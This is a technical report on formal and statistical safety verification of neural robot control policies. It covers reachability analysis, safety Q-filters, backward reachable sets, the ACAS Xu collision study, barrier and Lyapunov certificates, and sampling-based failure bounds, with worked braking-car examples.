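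When the robot must also reach a goal, the bias is reversed, because a run that stops early has not reached it. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo et al., 2021) shows that the discounted equation then gives a region inside the true one for any γ.

The usual remedy is to raise γ towards 1 during training, but this weakens the contraction, so training becomes less stable as accuracy improves. Chen and colleagues avoid this trade-off with a program that follows a run for a random number of steps, records the smallest margin, and uses the network's estimate of what happens next only some of the time. On a humanoid robot that had to keep its balance and avoid collisions, this gave more accurate boundaries than the discounted equation.

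Another option is to discount without moving the boundary. *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* (2025) proves that a different formula gives the exact safe region for every discount factor. Feng and colleagues describe a simple version for avoiding obstacles, which multiplies the margin k steps ahead by γᵏ. A negative margin stays negative, so the sign of V remains correct. However, the margins of distant collisions shrink toward zero. With γ at 0.9, a margin of −1 m 20 steps ahead contributes only −0.12 m, which a modest network error could turn positive.

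### Q-functions that a solver can check

A safety filter that uses V needs a model to predict where each proposed action leads. A filter that uses a *safety Q-function* doesn't, because Q(x, u) gives the margin that follows if the robot takes action u now and acts well afterwards. The filter rejects actions with a negative Q. But a Q-function learned from the discounted equation has that equation's optimistic bias, along with the network's own errors.

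Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks*, check two conditions on the trained network, regardless of how it was trained. Wherever Q(x, u) is zero or more, the state x must be outside the failure set, and the next state must offer at least one action whose Q is also zero or more. Together, these conditions guarantee that a safe action is available at every step. A solver searches the whole range of states and actions for a counterexample, so the result does not depend on any sampling distribution. If it finds one, training resumes on that example.

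A network that classifies no states as safe is useless, but it meets both conditions because there is nothing left to check. Li and colleagues found that ordinary fully connected networks drifted towards this outcome. The table gives the size of the safe set after fine-tuning on counterexamples and after verification.

| System | Ordinary network, fine-tuned | Ordinary network, verified | Multiplicative network, fine-tuned | Multiplicative network, verified |
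|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 0.058 | 0 | 0.785 | 0.529 |
| 2D double integrator | 0.038 | 0 | 0.648 | 0.472 |
| Unicycle | 0 | 0 | 0.768 | 0.690 |
| Robot arm | 0 | 0 | 0.664 | 0.496 |

The *multiplicative network* processes the state in one branch and both the state and the action in another, then multiplies the two results. This suits the physics of systems like the braking car, where the effect of the brake on the margin is (v/a)u, a product of speed and braking. An ordinary network can only approximate this product by adding up many pieces. The multiplicative network had fewer than half as many weights as the ordinary one.

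The double integrator, a mass pushed along a line, is essentially the braking car with an accelerator. The verified set was noticeably smaller than the exact safe set, which is known for this system. Before fine-tuning, the network labelled part of the hazard itself as safe, but the verified network no longer did.

The filter needs no model while the robot runs, but the proof needs one because the second condition refers to the next state. A heavier robot or a wetter road would invalidate the proof. The tests were also limited to small systems with three to six inputs, counting both states and actions, so a grid could have handled all of them.

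## Backward reachable sets of a fixed neural policy

Hamilton-Jacobi guarantees do not cover a neural policy that runs without a safety filter, so its designer needs to know from which states the policy itself drives the robot into failure. Backward analysis can find these states one time step at a time. If none of the robot's starting states is among them, the policy is safe for as many steps as the analysis covers.

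### Working around a network that has no inverse

Stepping backwards generally can't be done by running the network in reverse, from an action to the states that produce it. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons. A ReLU unit outputs zero for every negative input, so a zero could have come from infinitely many inputs. The weights can also map different inputs to the same output. For example, a layer that only adds its two inputs gives 5 for 1 and 4, and also for 2 and 3. Some researchers build networks that have an inverse, but requiring one would rule out many existing policies.

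Rober and colleagues therefore run the network only forwards. For a system with linear dynamics, one step back works like this:

1. Ignore the network. Using only the limits on the actions, find a box that contains every state from which some permitted action leads into the target set.
2. Bound the network over that box. A standard tool finds two linear functions of the state, one that is never below the network's output and one that is never above it.
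3. Treat every action between the two bounds as possible. Find the smallest and largest value of each state variable among the states in the box from which such an action leads into the target.

The result is a smaller box that contains every state the network sends into the target, and usually some others. The first step matters because linear bounds on a network are tight only over a small range of inputs.

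For nonlinear dynamics, the method replaces the equations of motion with piecewise-linear upper and lower bounds. It represents each ReLU exactly with a binary variable, so encoding the network adds no error. The resulting problem is a mixed-integer linear program, which usually takes much longer to solve than a linear program.

The designer also has to state an operating domain, the range of states that the robot can occupy. Without one, the backward reachable set of a wall would include a car 300 m away travelling at 300 m/s. The analysis then doesn't cover a robot that leaves the stated domain.

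### One step for a creeping car

Suppose the car is creeping up to the wall in a car park, slowly enough for the policy to set its speed directly. The distance d is then the only state variable. Once a second, the policy picks a speed u between 0 and 2 m/s, and the next distance is d − u. The policy is a network with two ReLU units:

u = ReLU(d − 1) − ReLU(d − 3).

The car moves at 2 m/s when it is more than 3 m from the wall, slows down between 3 m and 1 m, and stops at 1 m. Failure means coming within 0.5 m of the wall.

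At 2 m/s or less, the car can enter the failure set within a second only from 2.5 m or closer, so the candidate region runs from 0 to 2.5 m. The second ReLU unit is off throughout this region. The first unit's input, d − 1, runs from −1 to 1.5, so its output is at most 0.6d, the straight line joining its values at the two ends. The speed is therefore between 0 and 0.6d, and the car may enter the failure set if d − 0.6d ≤ 0.5, which means d ≤ 1.25.

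The exact answer is 0.5 m, because the car never moves when it is closer than 1 m. The method wrongly flags every state between 0.5 m and 1.25 m.

*Domain refinement* removes much of this error by repeating the calculation over the smaller region that the previous pass produced. In the second pass, the line above the ReLU is only 0.2d between 0 and 1.25 m, and the boundary drops to 0.625 m. Over that smaller region the first unit is also off, so the speed is exactly zero and the third pass gives a boundary of 0.5 m.

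This single step is also enough for every longer horizon, because the only states that lead into the failure set are already in it. A car that starts outside can therefore never enter. Rober and colleagues prove that this holds in general and use it to stop the backward computation early.

### May-sets for avoiding, must-sets for arriving

Now suppose the floor slopes, and the car also rolls forward by anything up to 0.2 m each second. A state then has many possible successors, and Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, define two kinds of backward set. If next(x) is the set of all possible successors of x and T is the target,

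may-set = {x : next(x) and T overlap}

must-set = {x : next(x) lies entirely inside T}.

For the failure set, the one-step may-set extends to 0.7 m and the must-set only to 0.5 m. A car at 0.6 m will be between 0.4 m and 0.6 m a second later, so it may or may not fail, and a proof of safety can't count 0.6 m as a safe starting position. The analysis therefore needs the may-set, and any approximation has to be an *outer* one that contains the whole set, because leaving out any part would be a false-safe error.

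Reaching a goal requires the opposite. Let the goal be to end the next second between 0.8 m and 1.2 m from the wall. The may-set of this goal runs from 0.8 m to 3.4 m, and the must-set from 1 m to 3.2 m. From 3.3 m, the car ends up between 1.1 m and 1.3 m, so it might miss. A promise of arrival can cover only the must-set, and the approximation has to be an *inner* one, with no states that belong outside. (A wider range of disturbances enlarges the may-set and shrinks the must-set.)

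The rolling car also shows how much the number of steps can matter. The may-set reaches 0.9 m two steps before failure and 3.1 m three steps before, so a two-step analysis would have certified a start at 3 m as safe. The policy stops the car at about 1 m and never reverses, so the car keeps rolling. From 3 m, it can be at 0.8 m after one second, 0.6 m after two and 0.4 m after three.

### Building an inner set from samples

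For nonlinear systems, outer sets came first. Sidrane and Tumova (2024), in *BURNS*, built inner ones, borrowing an idea from work on image classifiers, where a solver looks for the smallest change to a picture that alters its label. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Pick a state and simulate the policy from it. Discard the state if the run does not end in the goal.
2. Ask a solver for the smallest ball around that state that contains a state from which the robot could miss the goal.
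3. Keep the ball. Every state strictly inside it reaches the goal.
4. Repeat from other states, and take all the balls together as the inner set.

For the rolling car, a sample at 2 m gives a ball from 1 m to 3 m. The ball can't be larger because states just below 1 m can miss the target set. A second sample at 3 m gives a ball from 2.8 m to 3.2 m. Together, the two balls cover the whole must-set, from 1 m to 3.2 m.

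Bounds on the dynamics allow more outcomes than the true equations do. BURNS counts a state as reaching the goal only if all of those outcomes do, so looser bounds make the balls smaller, but every state in them still reaches the goal. To check a whole starting region, the solver searches for a starting state outside every ball. The amount of computation grows with the horizon, since a ball ten steps before the goal requires ten copies of the network and the dynamics in one optimisation problem.

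### What looking backwards can catch

Rober and colleagues trained a small network to steer a ground robot around a square obstacle. From a starting region centred on the obstacle's midline, the robot passes on one side or the other depending on its exact position. Forward analysis encloses all the robot's possible future positions in a single convex shape, which spans both routes and therefore covers the obstacle between them, so the proof fails. The backward reachable sets stayed close to the obstacle and did not overlap the starting region, which proved the policy safe. They took 2.0 seconds to compute, compared with 0.5 seconds for the forward analysis. Splitting the starting region in two would make the forward proof succeed only if the split exactly followed the boundary where the network switches from one route to the other.

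In a nonlinear version of the test, the backward reachable sets revealed an unplanned fault. They extended behind the obstacle, where the robot should already have been safe. The network gave the heading as an angle between 0 and 2π, and both ends of that range point straight ahead. The correct output was close to 0 just above the midline and close to 2π just below it. Because a ReLU network is continuous, it had to output π somewhere in between, which turned the robot around and sent it back into the obstacle.

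The certificate still held because the robot started on the opposite side from the fault. If the designers had measured the angle from −π to π, the fault would have appeared on the approach side, and the backward sets would have reached the starting region. A forward proof from the original starting region would not have revealed this. If the robot is later started somewhere else, the backward sets already show where the fault occurs.

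The boxes grow loose over several steps because the excess accumulates when each box becomes the target for the next step. Solving one problem with the constraints of several steps gives tighter sets but takes longer. On a double integrator, three variants of the method ended with boxes about 4 to 25 times as large as the tightest box around the true set.

Dividing the candidate region into pieces also helps, because the bounds on the network are tighter over each piece. With an even division, a proof for a simplified quadrotor with six state variables needed 15,625 pieces and took 1,365 seconds. Rober and colleagues used simulated runs to estimate where the true set lay, and divided only the regions that made the box too large. With a budget of 750 pieces, the same proof took 28 seconds.

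### FaBRIC: meeting in the middle

Akinwande and colleagues combine these parts in FaBRIC, which analyses most of the horizon forwards and only the last few steps backwards. To show that the policy avoids failure, FaBRIC checks that no forward set intersects the failure set and that the last one intersects no backward may-set. To show that the policy reaches a goal, it checks that the last forward set lies inside an inner must-set.

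FaBRIC computes the outer sets by domain refinement, which an earlier tool, DRIP, had applied only to linear dynamics. It begins with the whole operating domain, so it needs no prior limits on the network's actions. It repeats the calculation until a pass shrinks the box by less than about 1%, up to a maximum of ten passes.

To find each inner set, the program generates a box and keeps it only if forward analysis shows that everything reachable from it lies in the goal. Akinwande and colleagues tried three ways of generating the box. The simplest shrinks the outer box towards its centre. The second samples states inside the outer box and fits the largest box it can among the samples that reach the goal. The third looks for the largest box that contains no failed sample. The second method worked best overall.

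The tests used three standard problems: a cart called TORA and a unicycle-like car, each with four state variables, and the attitude control of an aircraft, with six. Each problem had a small, a medium and a large network, all trained to imitate a model predictive controller.

Five steps back from the failure set, FaBRIC's outer sets were about 3.5 times smaller than those of Rober and colleagues' tool on the cart, over 40 times smaller on the unicycle and over 2,900 times smaller on attitude control. These are volume ratios, which exaggerate the difference in high dimensions. In six dimensions, a factor of 2,900 makes each side of the box about 3.8 times shorter on average. The older tool also often ran out of time on the two harder problems, and the comparison uses whatever bounds it had reached by then. Some of the gain therefore comes from FaBRIC's speed, which is useful in practice but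 is weaker evidence of how tight the older method's bounds could be with more time.

The results for inner sets were more mixed. On the cart, BURNS found a set up to 1.7 times as large as the best new one, though it took about four times as long. On the other two problems, it found no usable set. For attitude control, it drew up to 50 million samples from the full six-dimensional domain, where hardly any state reached the goal. FaBRIC samples only inside the outer set, which is far smaller. The BURNS results come from Akinwande and colleagues' reimplementation, so the original code might do better.

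The table compares the time needed for a complete proof, in seconds. Each range covers the three network sizes.

| Problem | Steps forwards + backwards | Forward analysis alone | FaBRIC, avoiding failure | FaBRIC, reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart (TORA) | 15 + 5 | 2–3 | 6–9 | 10–17 |
| Unicycle | 47 + 3 | 1,158–2,928 | 260–409 | 261–385 |
| Attitude control | 8 + 2 | 5,823–7,223 | 3,459–4,182 | 7,350–10,659 |

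On the unicycle, FaBRIC was more than seven times as fast as forward analysis for the largest network. On the cart, it was slower because the problem was too easy for the extra work to save time. On attitude control, it was faster at checking that the system avoids failure but slower at checking that it reaches the goal.

However, a single forward run checks both properties, while FaBRIC needs a separate run for each. With both runs counted, FaBRIC's speed advantage on the unicycle falls to a factor of two to four, and on attitude control it takes about twice as long as forward analysis.

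Very little of this analysis runs backward, only 3 of 50 steps on the unicycle. A backward step takes more computation than a forward one because it includes solving the forward problem, and Akinwande and colleagues ran at least three-quarters of every horizon forward. Like a purely forward proof, the result covers only the chosen starting region.

### Collisions in an aircraft-avoidance system

ACAS Xu tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its designers first stored the advice in a huge lookup table, which later work compressed about a thousandfold into 45 small neural networks. These networks became a popular benchmark for verification tools. Most verification studies of them check single decisions, such as whether the network outputs a turn advisory when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Passing such a check doesn't rule out a collision, since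 the turn may come too late or the next advisory may undo it.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop instead. They avoid inverting the networks by rounding the state before it reaches them. A rounded state has only finitely many values in any region, so one can simply run the network on each. The search then goes backwards from a collision:

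1. Divide the unsafe states, in which the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation left, into small cells of position, heading and speed.
2. For each cell and each of the five possible pieces of advice, compute exactly where the aircraft were one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on the rounded versions of those earlier states, and discard any for which they would have given different advice.
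4. Repeat until no states are left, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, where the system first becomes active.

If the search reaches that distance, the rounded system has a path from an ordinary start to a collision. The path might exist only because of the rounding, so Bak and Tran make the cells smaller. They prove that this eventually either shows that the rounded system is safe or finds a collision in the original system.

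Collisions occurred in the original system. The analysis assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice instantly and exactly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. These assumptions make the finding stronger, because an intruder flying straight is one of the easiest cases the system has to handle. A proof of safety under the same assumptions would be worth much less, since real intruders turn and real pilots take time to respond.

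Bak and Tran obtained such a proof only after further restricting the speed of the system's own aircraft. The proof applies to the version with rounding and checks for collisions only once a second. Rober and colleagues object that rounding changes the policy's behaviour and that the method does not handle policies with continuous outputs. ACAS Xu chooses from only five pieces of advice, whereas most robot policies output continuous speeds or forces.

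### Training a policy to follow backward sets

Backward reachable sets can also be computed before the policy is trained. In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) start with a planned path to a target and compute a chain of sets around it, working backward from the end. From any state in one set, some permitted action takes the robot into the next set under any disturbance within the assumed limits. Each set is an inner approximation that stays clear of obstacles.

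Xu and colleagues then train a network to choose such actions. For each time step, they sample 100 states from that step's set, 60 of them near its edge, where steering back to the path is hardest. The training loss measures how far the next state lands from the centre of the next set and adds a steep penalty for landing outside it. The network's structure guarantees that it outputs the planned action whenever the robot is exactly on the path.

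The method was tested in simulation on a car that had to pass three obstacles. Training took seven to nine minutes for each of three starting points. In 1,000 runs from each point, the car always reached the target without a collision, even though random disturbances were up to three times the limits in the stated model.

The car also succeeded from outside the computed sets. When Xu and colleagues enlarged one starting set by 30% in every direction, more than half of the new starts lay outside the original, and all 1,000 runs succeeded. From another point outside the sets, an earlier controller that solves an optimisation problem at each step found no action leading into the next set, but the network still brought the car to the target. These successes do not contradict the calculation, because inner sets by design leave out some states from which the network can reach the target.

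The sets guarantee that a suitable action exists, but they don't prove that the network will choose it. Xu and colleagues state that their learned controller has no formal guarantee, and offer a statistical one instead. If 1,001 runs come from the same distribution, the chance that the last one does worse than all the others is at most 1 in 1,001, which gives the 99.9% they report. They considered verifying the finished network with reachability tools, but judged that these handle too few state variables and time steps for path tracking.

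## Lyapunov and barrier functions as certificates

Backward analysis covers a fixed number of steps unless its sets stop growing, and its bounds tend to loosen as the steps accumulate. A certificate function can cover every future step. It assigns a number to each state, and the designer proves that this number obeys a rule over a single step from every state in a region. If the rule holds, a robot that starts in the region never leaves it, so there is no need to compute its trajectory. Designers use barrier functions to prove that the robot stays out of the failure set, and Lyapunov functions to prove that it converges to a desired resting state.

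### Barrier functions for one policy

A *barrier function* h certifies a fixed policy if it meets three conditions:

1. h is zero or more at every state where the robot may start.
2. h is negative at every failure state.
3. Wherever h is zero or more, the policy keeps its rate of change at −kh or above, for some positive constant k.

The first two conditions put the starting states and the failure set on opposite sides of the boundary h = 0, and the third stops the robot from crossing it. h can fall quickly when it is large, but the permitted rate shrinks to zero as h approaches zero.

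For a policy that always brakes the car at 3 m/s², one candidate is h = d − v²/6 − 1, the distance that would be left between the car and the wall after stopping, minus a spare metre. At the wall, h is −1 or lower. Distance changes at the rate −v and speed at the rate −3, so h changes at −v + (v/3) × 3 = 0, which satisfies the third condition for any k. The policy is therefore safe from every state where h is zero or more, including 25 m from the wall at 12 m/s. If h had not met the conditions, the policy might still have been safe, because another function might have met them.

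### Control barrier functions for any policy

A *control barrier function* must meet a weaker version of the third condition: at each state, at least one permitted action must keep the rate of change of h at −kh or above. This definition allows a safety filter to constrain whatever policy controls the robot. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) use it in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*.

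For a car that can brake at up to 6 m/s², a suitable function is h = d − v²/12 − 1. At 12 m/s, braking at u changes h at the rate 2u − 12. With k set to 1 per second, the condition becomes

u ≥ 6 − h/2.

At 25 m from the wall, h is 12 and the car may coast. It must brake at 3 m/s² or more at 19 m, at 5 m/s² or more at 15 m, and at the full 6 m/s² at 13 m. The filter therefore increases the minimum braking gradually instead of requiring full braking only at the last moment. If the gentle policy commands 3 m/s² at 15 m, the filter raises it to 5 m/s².

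Without the filter, this h provides no guarantee for the gentle policy. Braking at 3 m/s² from 12 m/s makes h fall by 6 m per second, which violates the condition at any distance under 19 m.

### Lyapunov functions and the largest level that fits

A *Lyapunov function* L is zero at the equilibrium, the state where the robot should come to rest, and positive everywhere else. It must also decrease at every step under the policy. (Most papers write it as V, but this report uses V for the value function.) If the robot stays where these conditions hold, it converges to the equilibrium, so a Lyapunov function can certify part of the *region of attraction*, the set of states from which the robot converges. Convergence is a stronger requirement than safety, since a drone that circles forever without hitting anything is safe but never converges. The certified region must also exclude the failure set.

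Suppose a car should park 1 m from a wall, and e is its offset in metres from that spot, so the wall is at e = −1. Once a second, a badly tuned policy moves the car toward the spot by 1.5 times its offset, so it overshoots and its next offset is −0.5e. Each step cuts the Lyapunov function L = e² to a quarter of its value, so L decreases over the whole box of states between the wall and e = 3.

Even so, most of that box can't be certified with this L, and part of it is unsafe. From e = 3, the car's next offset is −1.5, which is half a metre beyond the wall. L falls from 9 to 2.25, as required, but some states with L = 2.25 are outside the box.

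The remedy is to keep only the levels of L that fit inside the box. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) finds the lowest value of L among the states outside the box that the robot could reach in one step. Every state with a lower L belongs to the certified region. A robot that starts there can't leave the box, because leaving would require L to increase. For the parking car, the reachable states outside the box run from −1.5 to −1, and the lowest L there is 1. The certified region is therefore −1 < e < 1, or up to 2 m from the wall.

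The policy actually parks safely from anywhere closer than 3 m, and a better-shaped function can certify most of the starting positions that the previous one missed. Let L equal the offset e on the far side of the parking spot and 1.8|e| on the near side. L still decreases at every step, but its lowest value beyond the wall is now 1.8, so the certified region extends to 2.8 m. Neural networks are attractive as Lyapunov functions because they can take many shapes.

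One can also change the condition. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses a level ρ and requires that, at every state in the box where L is below ρ, L decreases and the next state is still in the box. The certified region can then touch the sides of the box. With the original L = e², the condition holds for ρ = 4 and certifies the full 3 m.

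### Training the policy and its certificate together

A designer could train a policy first and look for a Lyapunov function afterwards, but training them together lets the policy change to suit the proof. Ledesma Martin and Pauli do it in four steps:

1. Train the policy network to imitate a standard linear controller, designed for motion near the equilibrium.
2. Train a second network to act as L for this policy, penalising every sampled state where L fails to fall by a set amount.
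3. Train both networks together. Every ten rounds, search for *counterexamples* by starting from random states and following the gradient towards the largest increase in L. Add the violations to the training data.
4. Send both networks to a verifier. If it finds a violation, add that state to the data and return to the third step.

The first two steps matter because joint training from random weights often fails. A random policy may make the robot unstable, and then no function can satisfy the conditions.

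The verifier has to check the states between the samples. One option is a *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a logical formula. The designer uses it to search for a state that breaks the Lyapunov condition, and if none exists, the proof is complete. *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) uses the solver dReal, which works with whole ranges of states.

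For the parking car with L = e², one step changes L by 0.25e² − e². Between e = 1 and e = 2, the first term is at most 1 and the second removes at least 1. Bounding the terms separately therefore shows only that the change is at most zero, which does not prove a decrease. The solver then splits the range. The change is at most 0.5625 − 1 = −0.4375 between 1 and 1.5, and at most 1 − 2.25 = −1.25 between 1.5 and 2, so L decreases throughout the range.

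Splitting always fails next to the equilibrium. For offsets between 0 and any width w, the upper bound is 0.25w² − 0, which is positive however small w is. Hu and colleagues therefore analyse a small ball around the equilibrium separately, using a linear approximation of the motion. They use sampling to estimate how far the motion departs from that approximation, so this step is not a strict proof. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025), in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, instead add a quadratic term to L that guarantees a decrease within a calculated radius. Ledesma Martin and Pauli leave a small neighbourhood unchecked, so their proof can show at best that the robot ends up close to the equilibrium.

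### Bounding one neuron at a time

Treating the two terms separately ignores that both contain the same e. A leading neural network verifier, α,β-CROWN, preserves more of such dependencies between terms because it bounds each neuron with straight lines instead of fixed numbers.

The first ReLU unit of the creeping car's policy from the previous section outputs ReLU(d − 1). For distances d between 0 and 2.5 m, the upper line for this output is again 0.6d. The lower line is α(d − 1), where the slope α can be anything from 0 to 1.

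The best slope depends on the rest of the condition. Suppose the verifier needs a lower bound on the unit's output minus 0.5d. With α = 0, the bound is −0.5d, which falls to −1.25 at the far end of the range. With α = 1, it is 0.5d − 1, which falls to −1 at the wall. With α = 0.5, the terms in d cancel and the bound is −0.5 everywhere, which is the true minimum. The program tunes the slopes of all the neurons to get the highest bound it can.

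For a whole network, the program works backwards from the output, replacing each uncertain neuron with its upper or lower line, whichever keeps the bound valid. The result is one linear function of the state that never exceeds the quantity in the condition. The minimum of a linear function over a box is at a corner, so it is easy to find. If this minimum is positive, the condition holds throughout the box. Otherwise, *branch and bound* cuts the box in two and tries again on each half, where the lines fit more closely. Li and colleagues report in their tutorial that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. If time runs out before every box is settled, the result is inconclusive.

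The program can also split on a neuron, treating its "on" and "off" cases separately. In the "on" case, the example quantity is exactly 0.5d − 1. Its minimum over the full range is −1, at d = 0, where the neuron is off. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes how β-CROWN includes the missing constraint, d ≥ 1, in the bound. Since d − 1 is never negative when the neuron is on, subtracting β(d − 1) with β ≥ 0 can only lower the quantity, so the result is still a valid lower bound. With β = 0.5, the result is −0.5 for every d, which is the correct minimum for this case.

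Vertovec and colleagues applied similar line-based bounds to neural control barrier functions. Here the verifier must also bound the network's slopes and multiply them by the robot's motion. On two problems with networks of two 64-unit layers, their program took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while dReal took about 11 and 30 minutes. It also verified a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units in 145 seconds, while dReal timed out. Their hardest problem took 36 minutes and required about three million regions, so the number of regions can still grow quickly.

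A designer can also train the network to raise the line-based bounds directly, because these bounds change smoothly with the network's weights. The tutorial reports that this made one quadrotor model five times faster to verify than a model trained on counterexamples.

### Aiming for the true boundary with Zubov's theorem

A valid certificate may cover only a small part of the true region of attraction. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) try to find the true boundary in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, using a theorem by Vladimir Zubov. The theorem describes a function W that is 0 at the equilibrium and rises towards 1 at the edge of the region. If W falls along the robot's motion at the rate Ψ(1 − W), where Ψ is positive away from the equilibrium, the region on which W is defined is exactly the region of attraction.

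For example, suppose a single variable x changes at the rate −x + x³. It returns to zero if it starts between −1 and 1, and grows without bound if it starts beyond them. The function W = x² changes at the rate 2x(−x + x³) = −2x²(1 − x²), which fits Zubov's equation with Ψ = 2x². W reaches 1 at x = ±1, the boundary of the region of attraction.

For a robot, one can estimate W by simulation. The program adds up, over time, a measure of the robot's distance from the equilibrium, then maps the total to a value from 0 to 1. A run that never settles has an infinite total, so its W is 1. In practice, the program simulates only a short stretch and uses the network's estimate for the rest.

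The first stage trains the policy and W together, on one batch of states inside the estimated region and another outside it. Separate batches matter when the region is small, as with the cartpole (a pole balanced on a moving cart), where the final region filled less than 1% of the training box. The box grows during training to include the farthest points on runs that settle. The second stage searches for counterexamples and trains on them.

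The table compares region volumes, averaged over repeated training runs, with the best result from three earlier methods. Volumes are comparable only within a row.

| System | State variables | Best earlier method | Two-stage method | Strongest check of the two-stage region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 20.2 | 57.6 | Proof, 4 seconds |
| Pendulum with strong motor | 2 | 487.5 | 2,946.5 | Proof, 4 seconds |
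| Cartpole | 4 | 0.93 | 306.1 | Proof, 21 hours |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 44.5 | 6.6 million | Search for counterexamples |
| 3D quadrotor | 12 | None | 1.2 billion | Sampled runs |

On all six two-variable problems, the new regions were about 2 to 6 times as large as the best earlier ones. α,β-CROWN verified each in 3 to 4 seconds, while dReal took between 2 minutes and 11 hours and returned no answer for the cartpole. The cartpole region was 330 times as large as the earlier one, but the earlier method had succeeded in only one of five training runs.

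The roughly 150,000-fold gain for the planar quadrotor is less well established. In six dimensions, it corresponds to a region about seven times as wide in each direction. A gradient search found no violations of the Lyapunov condition there, but no verifier proved that the robot converges from the whole region. A separate proof, which took 58 hours, showed only that the quadrotor never leaves a smaller inner set. For the 3D quadrotor, longer searches often still found violations, although more than a million sampled runs all converged.

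Tests with parts of the method removed show that a system can pass on sampled trajectories while violations remain undetected. After the first stage alone, the cartpole passed the trajectory test in every training run, but the gradient search found violations every time. When trained on counterexamples without the first stage, it failed even the trajectory test.

Small mistakes in a policy can also invalidate a certificate. Li and colleagues tested released networks from an earlier method on a double integrator, which should receive zero control input at its intended equilibrium. The policy applied an input of 0.37 there, so that point was not an equilibrium.

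### Building some of the conditions into the network

Ledesma Martin and Pauli reduce the amount that needs proving by choosing networks that are positive by design. Their most successful one, a *Polyak-Łojasiewicz network*, has the form

L(x) = ½ |G(x) − G(0)|²,

where G is a network that can shrink or stretch the distance between two states only within fixed limits. Since G never maps two different states to the same point, L is zero only at the equilibrium. The verifier then has to check only that L decreases. Although the paper calls L a *control Lyapunov function*, a name that normally requires only that some action lowers it, the check uses the trained policy's own actions. The certificate therefore covers that policy without a safety filter.

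After verifying the training box, the program checks successive rings around it, without retraining, until one fails. On a pendulum, the structured network certified an average area of 132 before this expansion and 821 after it, compared with 60 and 324 for a plain quadratic function. On a path-tracking vehicle, the network certified 13.6 before expansion and 24 after it, compared with 12.1 and 56 for the quadratic function. There, the simpler function continued to satisfy the condition farther from the training data, so extra flexibility does not always produce a larger certified region.

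The limits on G also affect the size of the region. When Ledesma Martin and Pauli lowered the limit on the ratio between G's largest and smallest stretch from 4 to 2, the expanded pendulum region grew from 558 to 1,511. A lower limit makes the level sets of L rounder, so they can fill more of the box before touching a side. This comparison used one training run per setting, and both test systems had only two state variables.

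### The model and the measurements

All these proofs use a model to calculate the robot's motion. Ledesma Martin and Pauli model their pendulum in steps of 0.05 seconds, which only approximates its continuous motion. Hu and colleagues learn the model from data, and they recover the true motion exactly if it is a combination of functions they already know and the data are rich enough and free of noise. For noisy data, they extend the certificate's conditions to cover a set of models. Without exact recovery or this extension, the certificate applies to the learned model, and the real robot may behave differently.

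If the parking car's wheels carry it 40% farther than the policy intends, it moves by 2.1 times its offset instead of 1.5. Its next offset is then −1.1e, and L grows by 21% each second. A car that starts half a metre beyond its parking spot, well inside even the smallest certified region, swings back and forth more and more widely until it hits the wall after nine seconds.

The proofs also assume that the policy receives the true state. If the wheels work correctly but the distance sensor reads half a metre too high, a car 1.6 m from the wall behaves as if it were 2.1 m away. It starts a 1.65 m move towards the wall and hits it within a second.

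## Regions certified by sampling, and what a changed distribution does to them

Random testing requires only a simulator or the robot itself, whereas certificate functions require equations for the robot's motion and a solver that can handle them. The designer draws starting states and disturbances at random, runs the policy, counts the failures, and calculates how high the failure probability could plausibly be. This bound holds for the distribution the designer sampled from, so a change in that distribution can invalidate it.

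### From a count of failures to a bound

Suppose a policy fails on 1% of random starts. The probability that it succeeds on all of n independent runs is 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 1% at n = 459. A policy that fails more often is even less likely to succeed on all 459. After 459 runs without a failure, a designer can therefore claim with 99% confidence that the failure probability is at most 1%.

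The number of samples needed is the same for a braking car and a humanoid robot, because it doesn't depend on the number of state variables. Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026), in *SMC-ES*, used this kind of sampling test on a simulated humanoid. They write that their policy never falls, whatever its initial state, but the certificate still allows a small probability of falling.

The bound still holds after a few failures, but it is looser. With k failures in N runs, the lower limit on the success probability at 99% confidence is the 1% quantile of the distribution Beta(N − k, k + 1). *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) uses this limit, known as the Clopper–Pearson bound, for tasks that end in success or failure. One failure in 459 runs raises the upper limit on the failure probability from 1% to about 1.4%.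 A designer who wants to tolerate one failure and still claim 1% has to plan for 662 runs in advance. A designer who instead keeps adding runs and stops when the results look good needs a different method, such as e-values, which stay valid however often one checks them.

### The conformal quantile

Counting failures ignores how close each run came to failing. *Conformal prediction* uses that information by giving each run a score, with higher scores being worse. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, describe the basic recipe. Collect K independent calibration runs, sort their scores from lowest to highest, and take the one at position

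p = (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.

The next run's score will be no higher than this bound with probability at least 1 − δ. The only assumption is that the new run is interchangeable with the K earlier runs, so its score is equally likely to take any of the K + 1 places in the ranking.

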